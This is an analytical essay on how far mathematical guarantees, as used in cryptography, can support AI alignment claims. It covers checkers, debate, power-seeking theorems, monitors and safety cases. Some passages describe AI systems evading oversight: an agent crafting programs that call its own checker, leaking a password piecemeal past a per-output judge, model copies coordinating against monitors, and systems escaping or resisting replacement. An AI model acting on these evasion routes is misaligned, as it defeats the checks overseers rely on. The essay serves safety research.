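A checker doesn't have to decide every case, because it can reject whatever it can't prove safe. Linux does this with eBPF programs, which extend the core of the operating system. This is a strong reply to these theorems, since approving an unsafe program is usually much worse than rejecting a safe one. The gatekeeper in guaranteed safe AI relies on the same idea.

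The drawback is that the checker refuses some safe programs. Pérez-Acle measured this for a very crude checker, which approves a program only if the forbidden instruction appears nowhere in it. It approved 71.9% of the safe programs in a complete collection of tiny ones with three internal states, but only 47.3% when there were five. A better checker could approve every safe program this small, but when programs have unlimited time and memory, any checker that never approves an unsafe program must also refuse some safe ones. For any such checker, we can write a program that searches for evidence of its own safety that the checker would accept, and performs the forbidden action if it finds any. The checker can never approve this program, so the program searches forever and does no harm. Refusals can also be dangerous, for example if an agent has to shut down a failing pump and can't prove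 in time that doing so is safe.

Engineers can also avoid the problem by building only systems they can prove things about, as Omohundro advocates. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, suggest starting from a few components that are proven to be aligned and combining them only in ways that preserve alignment. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because it only rules out a method that works for arbitrary programs. But developers would have to give up their usual approach of training a large network first and then investigating what it has learned.

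Melo and colleagues also require the system to halt. They define alignment using a judge, a function that approves or rejects each output for a given input. An ordinary neural network always halts, so if its inputs are L bits long, one could in principle check its alignment by running it on all 2ᴸ inputs and applying the judge to each output. For a black-and-white image of 32 × 32 pixels, that would take 2¹⁰²⁴ runs, so Melo and colleagues prefer to apply the judge to each output during use and replace any it rejects with a harmless one.

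This filter works only if the network produces an output for the judge to examine. An agent that calls a network in a loop may never finish, so Melo and colleagues would add a counter that forces it to stop.

They suggest that once a system is sure to halt, its other properties become decidable, but that is true only if the inputs are also limited in size. For example, a program could take an even number greater than 2, test whether it is the sum of two primes, and perform the forbidden action if it isn't. This program always halts, but it is safe on every input only if Goldbach's conjecture is true.

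The halting approach therefore rules out open-ended operation and unlimited inputs, and somebody still has to write the judge. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that making alignment decidable doesn't make a system aligned. A judge that examines one output at a time could also miss harm spread over several, as when an agent leaks a password one character at a time.

Gumbau Mezquita objects that no algorithm can certify a property across all possible finite hardware. The objection is weak if a developer needs the guarantee for one known machine, but stronger if the system can move itself to other machines.

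Another option is to let the program run and have a monitor block the forbidden action when the program attempts it. The monitor doesn't have to predict anything, but it has to recognize the action and stop it in time. It also can't enforce every rule. For example, checking whether an output depends on a secret requires comparing what the program does with two different secrets, and a monitor watching a single run can't make that comparison.

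Developers can also accept less than certainty. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) argues that formal certification is impossible for open-ended inputs, but that limited or probabilistic assurance remains possible. Such assurance leaves some chance of failure, which could be serious if an AI system can influence where the failures occur.

### Applying the same scrutiny to negative results

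Undecidability rules out a perfect method for judging all programs, but it doesn't prevent anyone from building a system that behaves well, or even from proving that a particular system does. People nonetheless cite impossibility theorems as evidence about alignment as a whole. For example, *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) uses several of them to support its claim that alignment is not solvable.

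Negative theorems depend on idealized models, just as security proofs do. Rice's theorem assumes unlimited memory, so strictly speaking it doesn't apply to any real computer. It is still relevant to them, because even a machine with one megabit of memory has about 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible states. Pérez-Acle proved that a checker that is always right about programs using m bits of memory needs roughly m bits of memory itself, and may need on the order of 2ᵐ steps.

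However, these bounds describe the worst case, so a developer may learn little from them about the system they want to check. According to Agarwal, even checking ordinary feedforward networks over all their inputs is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method that always works. Yet the best verifier settled nearly all of that large set of problems, though they covered only small changes to particular images.

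Some negative results also need hardness assumptions. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) uses standard ones to prove limits on how well a filter much weaker than a model can block harmful prompts and responses.

The programs that call their own checker are as contrived as the signature scheme designed to fail with every real hash function. Cryptographers mostly disregarded such examples until researchers used the same trick against GKR. An AI agent that writes code and has a copy of its checker could also write a program that calls it, and Panigrahy and Sharan consider such calls plausible for general-purpose systems.

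How much the agent would gain depends on the checker. If the checker rejects whatever it can't prove safe, the trick produces only a harmless program that the checker refuses to run. If the checker must quickly answer yes or no, the agent may get a harmful program approved. A developer can therefore use the theorem to choose between the two designs.

Pérez-Acle also advises people who write specifications that a finite record can never establish that a program will always avoid something, but can establish that it did something, such as publishing a signed statement before acting. Rules that require an action are much easier to certify than rules that forbid one. They also guarantee less, since a program can sign the statement and then do something harmful.

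## How much an alignment theorem should raise confidence

Anyone who relies on a conditional guarantee has to estimate how likely its assumptions are to hold, and how likely the system is to fail if they don't. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) shows how to combine such estimates with an expert's calculated probability. It deals with scientific reports that put the chance of a catastrophe extremely low. The figure in such a report is the chance of catastrophe assuming its argument is sound.

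Let A mean that the argument is sound, which for a theorem includes its assumptions being true of the real system. Then

P(fail) = P(fail | A) × P(A) + P(fail | not A) × P(not A),

where the vertical bar means "given". Suppose a developer proves that an AI system will cause serious harm with a probability of at most one in a million. The developer is 90% confident in the argument and thinks the system would fail 10% of the time if the argument were unsound. The overall risk is then up to

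0.000001 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ 0.01.

That is about 1%, ten thousand times the figure in the theorem, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. Improving the proved bound to one in a billion would barely change the risk. Raising confidence in the argument from 90% to 99% would reduce the risk to about 0.1%, and so would a backup that cut the failure rate from 10% to 1% when the assumptions don't hold.

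How much the theorem should raise a developer's confidence depends on what they believed before. If they expected a 10% failure rate whether or not the assumptions held, the proof lowers their estimate of the risk from 10% to 1%, and a tighter bound could not lower it much further. If they already thought the system would almost certainly be safe under those assumptions, the proof adds little.

According to Ord and colleagues, a flawed argument that puts a risk at one in a billion is more likely to understate the risk than overstate it, because practically any other figure is higher. Physicists have stated much smaller probabilities. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a talk at a conference on global catastrophic risks that mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. It contrasts this with the physicist Lisa Randall's remark that a prediction of low risk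 is meaningless if the assumptions behind it are much less certain.

Cryptographers also state probabilities this small. In the GKR proof system, a false claim was supposed to have about a 2⁻¹²⁸ (3 × 10⁻³⁹) chance of passing the crucial check. Once a program could compute the hash, the attack worked every time. The example's 10% chance of failure when the argument is unsound may therefore be too optimistic if somebody is looking for the flaw. If that chance were 100%, the overall risk would be 10%.

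### The cases side by side

| Case | What the theorem guarantees | Strongest assumption | How to test it | What failed | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-domain hash signatures | Forging is about as hard as inverting RSA | The hash acts like a random function | Look for patterns in the hash | The first bound, at normal key sizes | The scheme, with better bounds |
| GKR with Fiat–Shamir | False claims almost never pass | The same, even for programs that compute the hash | Let attackers choose the program | The assumption | The interactive protocol |
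| OAEP | Requesting decryptions doesn't help an attacker | Random hashes, and an operation that is hard to undo | Attack both | A step in the proof | RSA-OAEP, with a looser bound |
| OCB2 | Nobody can forge a message | The block cipher looks random | Attack the cipher | A condition the proof relied on | OCB1, OCB3 and repaired versions |
| Wi-Fi handshake | The key stays secret | Safe parts stay safe together | Model the parts together | The ban on repeated nonces | The key's secrecy |
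| Lower bounds from ETH | Many problems are hard if 3-SAT is | 3-SAT takes exponential time | Look for faster algorithms | The assumption | The if–then statements |
| ML-KEM | A break would solve a lattice problem | Structured lattices are hard | Attack them, including with AI | The expected growth in security | The standard at its current sizes |
| Off-switch game | The robot gains by waiting | A rational human and accurate probabilities | Measure both sides' errors | Deference, after small changes to the model | A formula for tolerable error |
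| Prover-estimator debate | Answers are nearly always right | Training finds the equilibrium, and arguments are stable | Debate questions with known answers | The first published theorem | A corrected theorem with weak bounds |
| Bayesian guardrail | The true risk stays below a limit | The true theory has enough prior probability | No direct test | Coverage of the most useful settings | The theorem, for cautious settings |
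| CompCert | Optimizing a program doesn't change what it does | The formal models of C and the processor are accurate | Compile random programs | Parts outside the proof | The proved middle stage |
| Randomized smoothing | Small changes can't alter the label | Attackers make only small changes | Try larger, natural changes | Coverage of changes such as brightening | The guarantee for small changes |

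The theorem itself was correct in nine of these twelve cases. In the other three (OAEP, OCB2 and debate), the first published proof had errors. These proportions don't give a value for P(A), because people write more about guarantees that fail, and the table omits many that nobody has broken.

Most of the cryptographic failures involved schemes that people were using. The off-switch, debate and guardrail theorems have not been tested in real use, so their rows list only problems that researchers found on paper or in small experiments.

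### Differences between the two fields

Cryptographers can usually state exactly what they want. In the encryption game, the adversary guesses the result of a coin flip, and a program can check the guess. People disagree about what an AI system should do, and a program can't easily check whether the system did it.

In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (March 2026), Villa, Kohno and colleagues tried to write security games for AI systems. They represent good behaviour by a predicate φ, which returns true or false for each combination of prompt, context and result. An attacker wins by making the system produce a result for which φ is false. But φ is "not implementable", according to the paper, so nobody can write a program that decides who won. For example, an assistant asked "what is my next meeting?" might reply that it is the one after the current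 meeting, which is correct but useless. Users, developers and regulators may also want different versions of φ.

Researchers can still prove things about φ without computing it. Suppose one system proposes results that meet one requirement, and a second system reliably rejects results that violate another requirement. Villa and colleagues prove that if each system does its own job under attack, the combination meets both requirements under attack. This lets a developer break a large problem into smaller ones. The developer still has to show that the second system rejects the right things, and Villa and colleagues suspect that this system may have to be about as complex as the first.

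Cryptography also went 2,000 years without a settled definition of secrecy, so the current disagreement about good behaviour doesn't show that alignment will never have adequate definitions. But secrecy was a narrow goal, and people largely agreed on it once somebody had stated it precisely. A precise definition of "harmless" might only make the disagreements clearer.

The assumptions have also been tested to very different degrees. AES has withstood more than 25 years of public attacks, while the stability assumption behind prover-estimator debate dates from 2025. But an assumption's age can be misleading, as it was with the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that within two days of the refutation's announcement, two researchers had posted follow-up proofs that aimed for simplicity.

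AI may widen this gap. A model can try to refute a mathematical assumption around the clock, and a computer can check the result. Testing an assumption about how reliably people judge an AI system's proposals requires experiments with people, which are slower and harder to repeat.

Encryption failures may also be easier to recover from than alignment failures. A bank can replace a compromised key, and a browser can switch to another encryption scheme. Replacing a key doesn't make a stolen message secret again, and Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, notes that some encrypted data collected today could still cause harm if somebody decrypted it in a decade. But the damage is usually limited to what the key protected. An AI system that gained lasting control of important infrastructure might prevent its own replacement.

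When a failure could affect everyone, even a small chance of a flawed argument matters. Ord and colleagues considered a physics experiment that could destroy the Earth, which then had 6.5 billion people. Keeping expected deaths below 1,000 would require a total risk below about 1.5 in ten million. If the safety argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They chose these numbers only as an illustration, but the 1% in the earlier example is about 65,000 times their limit on total risk.

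Finally, cryptographers defend against an attacker outside the system. RSA has no goals, and attacking it doesn't change how it works. But training changes an AI system in response to what its developers reward. If the reward differs slightly from what they want, training can favour behaviour that exploits the difference.

Villa and colleagues define security as protection against malicious actors other than the model itself. A separate requirement, completeness, covers how often the system behaves well when nobody is attacking it. An attacker's advantage is the failure rate they cause minus the rate that completeness allows. If completeness allows a 10% failure rate, an attacker who causes a 10% failure rate has zero advantage. A low advantage is therefore reassuring only if completeness allows few failures.

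AI developers have an advantage over cryptographers because they can inspect a system's network, run copies of it and change its training, which cryptographers can't do to their attackers. Some alignment researchers also object to treating the system as an enemy from the start, because if it is trying to get around its safeguards, the developer has already failed to align it.

### Carrying the method over anyway

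Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan tell their students to expect different goals and adversaries in machine learning than in cryptography, but still propose using its method. Besides hardness assumptions, they allow assumptions that the hardware is secure or that only a limited number of parties collude.

Some cryptographic protocols work if fewer than a third of the participants are dishonest. That assumption about collusion can be reasonable for companies with competing interests, but it is harder to justify for copies of one AI model, because a flaw in the model's training could make all of them dishonest at once.

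Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan point out that ordinary methods for verifying a computation confirm only that a computer ran a specified program. A training run could follow its program exactly and still produce an inaccurate or misaligned model. The checker therefore has to test properties of the finished model, and somebody has to decide which properties matter.

Silvio Micali's remark "Either way, science wins" also applies only partly to alignment. It holds when breaking a cryptographic scheme would mean solving a famous problem. If a robot bypasses its off switch because its overseer made too many mistakes, we learn only that this overseer was less reliable than the designer assumed. That may be worth knowing, but the designer could have learned it more easily by testing the overseer.

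### What makes the argument more credible

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. To predict whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, for example, the theory might be Newton's laws, the model would include the positions and masses of the asteroid and planets, and the calculations would work out the path. If the calculations are correct or incorrect independently of the rest,

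P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculations correct).

In an alignment theorem, the theory might be that people's choices reveal what they want, and the model might be that a particular overseer errs less than 5% of the time. The calculation is the proof itself. Suppose the probabilities that these three are correct are 97%, 95% and 98%, which multiply to about 90%. Checking the proof by machine could raise the last probability almost to 100%, but the product would still be only about 92%.

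Checking calculations is still worthwhile, especially for long arguments. An influential safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory put the chance of producing a dangerous kind of matter below two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the analysis. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the analysis would have about a 0.3% chance of containing an error, which is far higher than the risk it reported.

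The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the reasoning behind the safety argument. The argument relied on the Earth having survived similar natural collisions. But people can only exist on a planet that has survived, so they would observe the same thing even if such disasters were common. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and calculated a risk below one in a trillion per year. As with RSA-OAEP, the conclusion held up although the original argument for it was wrong.

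A model can also be wrong when the theory behind it is right. In the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, the designers predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the relevant physics but left out a reaction involving lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy.

Trying to break an assumption tests it much faster than waiting for someone to notice a problem. The ten flawed security proofs that Koblitz and Menezes listed took a median of seven and a half years to be reported. If errors are reported at a steady rate with that median, a year without a report would lower a 10% suspicion of error only to about 9.2%. A failed attack that had an even chance of exposing the error would lower the same suspicion to about 5.3%. This makes the records of failed attacks that CIRG requested from AI companies especially useful.

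Replacing an assumption with a weaker one also helps. Many researchers relied on ETH because it is specific and easy to use. The weaker assumption that some problems in NP take exponential time has survived. According to Computational Complexity, OpenAI's algorithm doesn't improve on the roughly 2ⁿ steps that the best methods take for the travelling salesman problem, because translating the problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. A result that needed only the weaker assumption would have kept its support. But weaker assumptions often give weaker conclusions.

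OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which makes it very unlikely that both made the same mistake. According to its page, the text of *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* is mostly AI-generated, and people understand only some parts of it. A second proof and a computer check can make up for much of that limited understanding. But two proofs of the same alignment theorem would rest on the same assumptions, so the second would provide no evidence that those assumptions are true.

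A second theorem with different assumptions is more valuable. In the opening example, suppose two unrelated theorems each guarantee safety, and each has a 10% chance of being unsound. The chance that both are unsound is 1%, so the overall risk falls from about 1% to 0.1%. If half of each theorem's 10% comes from relying on the same estimate of human error, the chance that both are unsound is about 5.3%, and the risk falls only to about 0.5%.

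When people worried that the Large Hadron Collider might create black holes, physicists responded with a series of arguments, each covering the failure of the ones before it. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano argued that several theories imply such black holes would evaporate. If those theories are wrong, the black holes would probably keep an electric charge, and similar ones created by cosmic rays would already have revealed any danger. If that is wrong too, either the black holes would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or similar ones would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can see. A developer could similarly back up a theorem about an AI system's training with a limit on what the system can do if the training fails.

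### Are theorems mainly useful for their guarantees?

Some defenders of alignment theorems care less about the final probability than about what a proof requires people to write down. A designer can learn from the off-switch theorem, for example, to measure the overseer's errors and the robot's confidence. Negative results can also guide research. When a goal is impossible, Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan suggest asking for less security, assuming a weaker adversary or looking for a new kind of assumption.

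Omohundro makes the stronger claim that if a system guarantees a safety property, a formal proof of this exists, and that making the proof explicit has many benefits where it is practical. This is reasonable if "guarantee" means that the property follows from facts somebody could write down. But a system can be safe without anyone being able to prove it. For example, suppose a program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Most people would be comfortable running it without waiting for a proof, because mathematicians have checked so many even numbers.

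In a discussion of *a brief case for theorems*, a commenter considered examples such as crash tests, burglar-proofing and nuclear launch codes, and could think of no other field of safety that relies on theorems. Someone replied that computer security and blockchains do. That is correct, but both are digital systems with rules that people can write down, so they support using theorems for the software around an AI system more than for the system's effects on society.

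Critics also worry that theorems distract researchers. Recht (2026), in *Galactus the Devourer*, describes a pattern in applied mathematics. People build an elaborate model to solve a practical problem, the model raises new puzzles, and researchers then write dozens of papers solving the puzzles and forget the problem. Recht considers complexity theory the best example. ETH fits this description fairly well. It was meant to identify which problems take too long to solve, but Szeider found that OpenAI's refutation amounts to exhaustive search on every input that fits in a computer.

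Other critics would rather make failures survivable than try to prove that the first attempt will work. They expect weaker AI systems to fail in smaller ways first, which would give developers a chance to learn, the way most engineering improves. But a system may behave well until it becomes capable enough to exploit a flaw in its goals, so the early failures might not reveal the dangerous ones. A theorem could cover such a system before anyone built it, but only if the theorem's assumptions would still hold at that level of capability.

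The short essay *A perspective on AI safety* proposes a compromise. Researchers would take regularities already observed in large models, such as performance improving with size, and state them as explicit assumptions. They would derive defences from these assumptions, then look for conditions in which the assumptions fail. If someone broke a defence, the researchers could work out whether the algorithm or the assumption was at fault. Trying to break the assumptions is essential because a regularity seen in ordinary use might disappear when an attacker targets it.

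Debate research has already worked somewhat like this. Experiments with people exposed a weak assumption and prompted new theorems, which supports the view that theorems can direct useful experiments. Recht's criticism applies better to work that improves a bound without testing a doubtful assumption.

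## How to state a guarantee and what to rest on it

A theorem can direct useful research and still mislead people who know only its title. In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early AI alignment organization, warned that the word "provable" misleads people in this way. MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* starts with the gaps in Rabin's proof. It also mentions a 2007 signature scheme that other researchers broke two years later because its four-page proof contained an error.

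MIRI then applied the same reasoning to "Friendly AI", its name at the time for aligned AI. Nobody can be certain that a formal definition of friendliness captures everything people care about, or that a long proof has no mistakes, so MIRI's staff tried to avoid the phrase "provably Friendly". They still wanted proofs. MIRI quotes a 2005 comment by its researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who explained that if the axioms are consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten. An informal argument of that length could go wrong at any step.

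MIRI argued that a system proved correct might work, and that one without a proof "definitely won't work." The second claim is too strong, since AES works without such a proof.

Some cryptographers have looked for a more modest name than "provable security". Koblitz and Menezes prefer "argument" to "proof", and the term "reductionist security" makes clear that the result reduces one problem to another. Neither name caught on widely, and "provably" still appears in the titles of alignment papers. A better name would help only a little, because readers can misunderstand even a title in which every word is accurate.

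### A theorem about optimal policies

Many people who worry about advanced AI argue that a system with almost any goal would seek power, since money, computers and continued operation are useful for most goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues proved a version of this idea, called instrumental convergence, in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021).

The theorem is about an agent in a world with finitely many states, each of which gives some reward. The agent always knows which state it is in. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns as much reward as possible.

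Suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or enter a room and stay forever in one of two corners, and only the long-run average reward matters. Rewards of 3, 1 and 0 can be assigned to these three endings in six ways. Shutdown gets the 3 in two of them, and in the other four the optimal policy is to enter the room. If the room had 99 corners, entering it would be optimal in 99% of the assignments.

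This is the sense in which optimal policies "tend to" do something. Turner and colleagues take any reward function and count the ways of shuffling its rewards among the states. If one action leads to everything another action offers, or a copy of it, and possibly more, then at least as many shuffles favour the first action as the second. (The theorem has some further conditions on which states each action can reach.)

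"Power" is also a technical term, meaning roughly the average reward that an optimal agent could get from a state onwards, over many possible reward functions. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, while a state that lets the agent choose between two permanent endings has a power of 2/3. More power isn't always better, even for an optimal agent. In one of the paper's examples, the action that leads to more power is a detour and is optimal only a third of the time.

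Turner and colleagues cautioned that trained systems rarely have optimal policies and that agents usually can't observe everything relevant. They wrote that their results "do not mathematically *prove*" that superintelligent AI agents will seek power. But in the same paper, they began to extrapolate from the theorem to real AI systems. They expected their main conclusions to generalize, and conjectured that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

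### How far the theorem travelled

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) examines how people use such theorems to argue that AI could permanently disempower humanity. Others cite the theorems as support for weaker claims. Buhl and colleagues cite a follow-up to the 2021 theorem, among other works, when they say that modern training methods might produce systems with goals such as gaining power. They say only that this "might" happen, and they mention that experts disagree.

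Thorstad objects that the theorem doesn't establish the claim that the larger argument depends on. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad would rob a bank. Similarly, an agent may benefit from keeping its options open without wanting to disempower everyone else to do so. Disempowering people could even reduce its options, because there would be fewer agents to interact with.

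Thorstad also shows how much the result depends on how a modeller divides the world into states. Suppose the shutdown state is replaced with "Dreamland", a large group of connected states that the agent can never leave and where it only does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 98 states and the room still has two corners, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in 98% of assignments, so by the same kind of counting most reward functions now favour going there. It is reasonable to assume instead that a sensible agent would value all 98 states about equally, but doing so abandons the counting method that made shutdown look unlikely.

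Alexander Turner, the paper's lead author, has become one of its harshest critics. In May 2023 Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an earlier post about the theorem, calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment." A sequel, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022), had already dropped the assumption that agents are optimal and covered a much wider range of decision-makers. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), Turner called both papers "irrelevant counting arguments" and regretted spending thousands of hours proving such theorems.

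Turner gives two main reasons. First, reward in modern training controls how strongly each example changes the network, which doesn't mean the resulting system tries to maximize reward. Second, counting possibilities is a poor way to predict what training produces. Nearly all functions that fit a set of addition problems perfectly get most other additions wrong, so the same kind of counting would predict that a network can't learn to add. Networks do learn to add, because training favours some functions over others.

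None of this shows that AI systems won't seek power. When a commenter asked about training general-purpose systems for a very long time to achieve outcomes in many environments, Turner agreed that this could be "a very bad idea." A system trained to fetch coffee also gets no reward for being switched off, which is a reason to worry about shutdown that doesn't depend on counting shuffles. But evidence for such worries has to come from what developers reward and how training changes a system, which the 2021 theorem doesn't address.

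### The debate theorem, stated in full

People who cite a theorem are less likely to stretch it if its summary includes five things:

- what the theorem is about
- the property it establishes
- each assumption, with the evidence for it
- the bound in numbers
- what happens if an assumption fails

Prover-estimator debate is a good test of this format, because "debate makes AI honest" is such a tempting summary. The result of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in the corrected version of July 2026, concerns a prover, Alice, at an equilibrium of the debate game against an estimator, Bob. It establishes that her answers are correct on more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions drawn from a fixed source. It needs these assumptions:

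| Assumption | Possible evidence | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Training reaches the equilibrium | Training has stopped improving, and neither debater is holding back | There is no guarantee |
| Alice knows the answers to her subclaims | Tests on subclaims with known answers | Alice may lose when she is right |
| Her arguments are stable | Small changes to the subclaims rarely change the conclusion | Alice may lose when she is right |
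| The human judgments are correct | Trial debates on questions with known answers | False answers can win |
| Questions in use resemble those in training | Comparison of the two, and continued training | The error rate may rise |

In a fairly easy case, every claim rests on five subclaims, the argument is three levels deep, and the stability parameter ρ is 2. (A majority vote of five true subclaims is at least this stable.) Guaranteeing that more than 95% of answers are correct then requires Alice to know her subclaims and have stable arguments on all but one question in 1,600. The theorem's upper bound on Bob's work is nearly four trillion consultations of Alice's strategy, ignoring constant factors and the length of the question, even though the complete argument has only 125 basic claims.

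Unlike a one-line summary, this statement of the result shows that a developer should worry more about wrong human judgments than about unstable arguments.

It also gives the developer something to measure. In this example, an Alice who meets the assumptions can earn an average reward of at least 1/16, or 0.0625. If she earns 0.061 against a Bob who responds as well as he can, the theorem implies that at least 96.6% of her answers are correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using the average reward in this way to tell whether training has worked. However, Alice would also earn a high reward against a Bob who played badly. Measuring such a small average accurately could also take more than a million debates, because a single debate can have a reward close to 1.

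### Where a theorem fits in a safety case

A developer can record all these assumptions in a safety case. The UK's Ministry of Defence was using safety cases well before anyone applied them to advanced AI. The developer starts with a claim about the whole system and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. If the smaller claims don't logically imply the larger one, the developer also has to defend the division. The developer should also list possible "defeaters", facts that would undermine the evidence.

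In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, for example, an AI agent working in an offline data centre could cause harm by producing false research, sending out malicious code or escaping. The claim that these are the only three ways rests on experts having tried to think of a fourth. The whole argument could fail if staff don't follow the agreed procedure, so Buhl and colleagues suggest regular checks by outsiders.

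A theorem belongs near the bottom of this structure, as evidence for one of the smaller claims. It makes the step from assumptions to conclusion very reliable, but someone must then defend each assumption as a separate claim. A theorem can therefore lengthen a safety case. It may still improve the case, because the developer would otherwise have relied on some of those assumptions without noticing.

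Developers can also argue that the system isn't capable of causing the harm, or that other safeguards would stop it if it tried. UK AISI expects to combine theorems about training with tests of a model's behaviour and studies of its internals. Buhl and colleagues think several independent arguments might make a decent safety case even if each has flaws.

### Planning for an assumption to fail

Cryptographers expect some of their assumptions to fail, and they have several ways to limit the damage. The simplest is a safety margin. For example, a longer key usually adds little computation for its users but greatly increases the computation needed for known attacks.

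AI developers can leave margins too. If an off-switch theorem requires an overseer to make mistakes less than 5.3% of the time, they can insist on 1%. They can also limit the stakes. If no single decision can cost more than £1,000, and the developer checks and retrains the system after every 50 decisions, the developer can lose at most £50,000 before a correction. But these margins can shrink as a system improves. Buhl and colleagues point out that continued training might teach an agent to do the same damage with fewer bad actions. The training that makes an AI system more useful may also make it more dangerous, whereas lengthening a cryptographic key gives an attacker no new abilities.

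Layers are harder to make independent in AI than in hybrid encryption. A developer can combine alignment training with a monitor and a sealed-off data centre, but a monitor built from the same model it watches may share that model's blind spots. Resetting the data centre doesn't fully separate one run from the next either, because copies of a system might coordinate without communicating, by reasoning the same way. The data centre's physical isolation is probably the most independent layer, because it doesn't depend on how any model behaves.

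Monitoring an assumption works differently in cryptography and AI alignment. Thousands of people use the same encryption standard, so they can all learn of a weakness from one published attack. An assumption about a particular model and its overseers needs its own checks, and an update to the model can make old results worthless. But the developer can run those checks all the time, including tests of the overseers during their ordinary work. For each assumption, the developer should decide in advance what result would count as a failure. Otherwise the developer will be strongly tempted to explain a failure away.

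The developer also needs a plan for withdrawing the system. Switching to another encryption scheme often takes years. A company that runs its own model can restrict it, return to an earlier version or turn it off. But nobody can recall a model whose weights are public, or undo everything an agent has done. Withdrawal mustn't depend on the assumption whose failure made it necessary. Carey's separate shutdown module would meet this condition, provided the system can't bypass it.

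### What developers and regulators ask for

According to Buhl and colleagues, Google DeepMind committed in 2025 to producing safety cases for future systems that cross certain capability thresholds. Anthropic committed to producing similar documents in 2024, as did OpenAI in 2025. A safety case requires structured argument and evidence, but a developer can write one without a theorem or a numerical limit on risk.

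The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more specific, though signing it is voluntary. Signatories that develop the most capable models must estimate how likely and how severe certain large-scale harms are, but the estimates may be qualitative. They must also include a safety margin, justify accepting the remaining risk, and describe foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The code doesn't require a formal proof, and a developer who had one would still need to say when its assumptions might fail.
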